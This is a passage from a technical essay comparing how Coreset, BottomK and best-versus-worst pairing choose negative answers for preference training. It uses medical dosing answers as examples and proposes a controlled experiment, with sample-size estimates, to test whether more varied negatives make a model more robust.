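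This comparison makes Coreset look better than it should, though, because Coreset would reject one answer from that cluster even if the reward model had scored them all correctly. If the reward model scores only one answer wrongly, BottomK limits the damage just as well, because the protection depends on the number of negatives rather than their variety. The wrongly rejected answer gets the entire downward push in a best-versus-worst pair, but only a quarter of it with any four equally strong negatives.

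A more promising use of coverage may be to check the reward model. Gupta and colleagues suggest, as future work, that developers could use the varied answers collected over several rounds to refine or re-check its scores. A pharmacist who read one ibuprofen answer from each of Coreset's four clusters would see y7 and could correct its score before training. A pharmacist who read only the four lowest-scored answers would miss it, because those are all useless replies. This seems safer than automatically rejecting an answer from every cluster, because a person would decide which answers were bad.

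### How coverage can make matters worse

AMPO chooses its only positive by score, so covering more clusters gives no protection when a faulty answer comes top. Suppose the reward model gives y8, which omits the drug interaction, a score of 0.95. The methods would then choose:

| Method | Positive | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst pair | y8 | y3 |
| BottomK, four negatives | y8 | y3, y4, y5, y6 |
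| Coreset, four negatives | y8 | y2, y3, y7, y9 |

All three promote the dangerous answer, but Coreset also pushes down two good ones. It even trains the model to prefer y8 to y7, though both have the same fault. Random scoring errors would rarely put y8 above y1. If each score had an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, this would happen less than 0.3% of the time. A reward model that consistently overrates confident prose could make the mistake on many prompts.

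Embeddings can also hide the fault that coverage is supposed to find. Embedding models often fail to distinguish numbers, so the answer with ten times the right dose may not get its own cluster. If it joins the 11 good answers and the reward model's score doesn't reflect the wrong dose either, it has only about a 1 in 12 chance of scoring lowest in the cluster. Otherwise, Coreset rejects a correct answer and the dangerous one gets no direct feedback.

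Even when the scores and clusters are accurate, suppressing good answers can make a model less robust. Answer y9 asks which medicine the person takes. This may seem dispensable on a familiar question, but it is much more useful when a user names a brand that the model doesn't recognise. A model that has learnt not to ask is then more likely to guess what the medicine contains, when it could have found out by asking.

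Similar harm could occur with refusals. A pool of answers to a hostile prompt may contain a short refusal, an explanation and an offer of safer help. If these fall into separate clusters, Coreset will promote one and reject at least one of the others. This is worth avoiding because Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less often.

### The missing experiment

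None of these studies isolates the effect of covering more kinds of answer. A suitable experiment would train several copies of one model with the same prompts, answer pools and loss, and the same positive for each prompt. Every copy would get the same number of negatives per prompt, say four. One group would get four negatives with the same fault, and the other would get four with different faults.

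The two sets of negatives should have similar scores, lengths and probabilities under the starting model, so that only their variety differs. A third group could get randomly chosen negatives.

People should identify the faults at first, because clusters could be wrong. For example, pharmacists might label answers to medical questions as correct, wrong about the dose, wrong about an interaction or needlessly unhelpful, and only the faulty answers would be used as negatives. The developers could then repeat the experiment with Coreset's clusters in place of the labels. If coverage helped with the labels but not with the clusters, the problem would be the grouping or Coreset's rejection of good answers.

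To measure robustness, the developers would leave one kind of fault and one class of medicines out of the training data. Afterwards they would compare the groups on:

- how often each fault occurs on familiar questions, including the fault left out of training
- how often the faults occur on questions about the missing class of medicines
- how often attacks of an unfamiliar kind succeed
- how often the model refuses harmless requests, including ones that resemble harmful requests
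- how many kinds of good answer it still gives at several temperatures

If training on a broader set of negative responses reduced only the faults in those responses, coverage would be useful for correcting known problems, but there would be no sign that the improvement extended to other faults. It would be much better evidence of robustness if the fault left out of training also became less common, without an increase in needless refusals.

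Testing resistance to reward errors would need another set of runs. The developers could raise the score of every answer that omits an interaction, enough that some become positives, and let each selector choose its negatives using the altered scores. Pharmacists who hadn't seen the scores could then judge which selector's models gave more dangerous advice.

The experiment would need many answers to detect changes in rare faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 2,300 independent answers. For a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, each would need about 23,500. Methods for estimating rare events might reduce these numbers. Each group would also need several training runs.

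A larger version could compare variety of answers with variety of prompts. With 10,000 training answers, a developer could use 5,000 prompts with one positive and one negative each, or 2,000 prompts with one positive and four negatives each. In Gupta and colleagues' similar comparison for MPO, more answers per prompt did better, but they measured only win rates on AlpacaEval 2. On unfamiliar medicines or hostile requests, the 3,000 additional prompts might well help more than the additional negatives.
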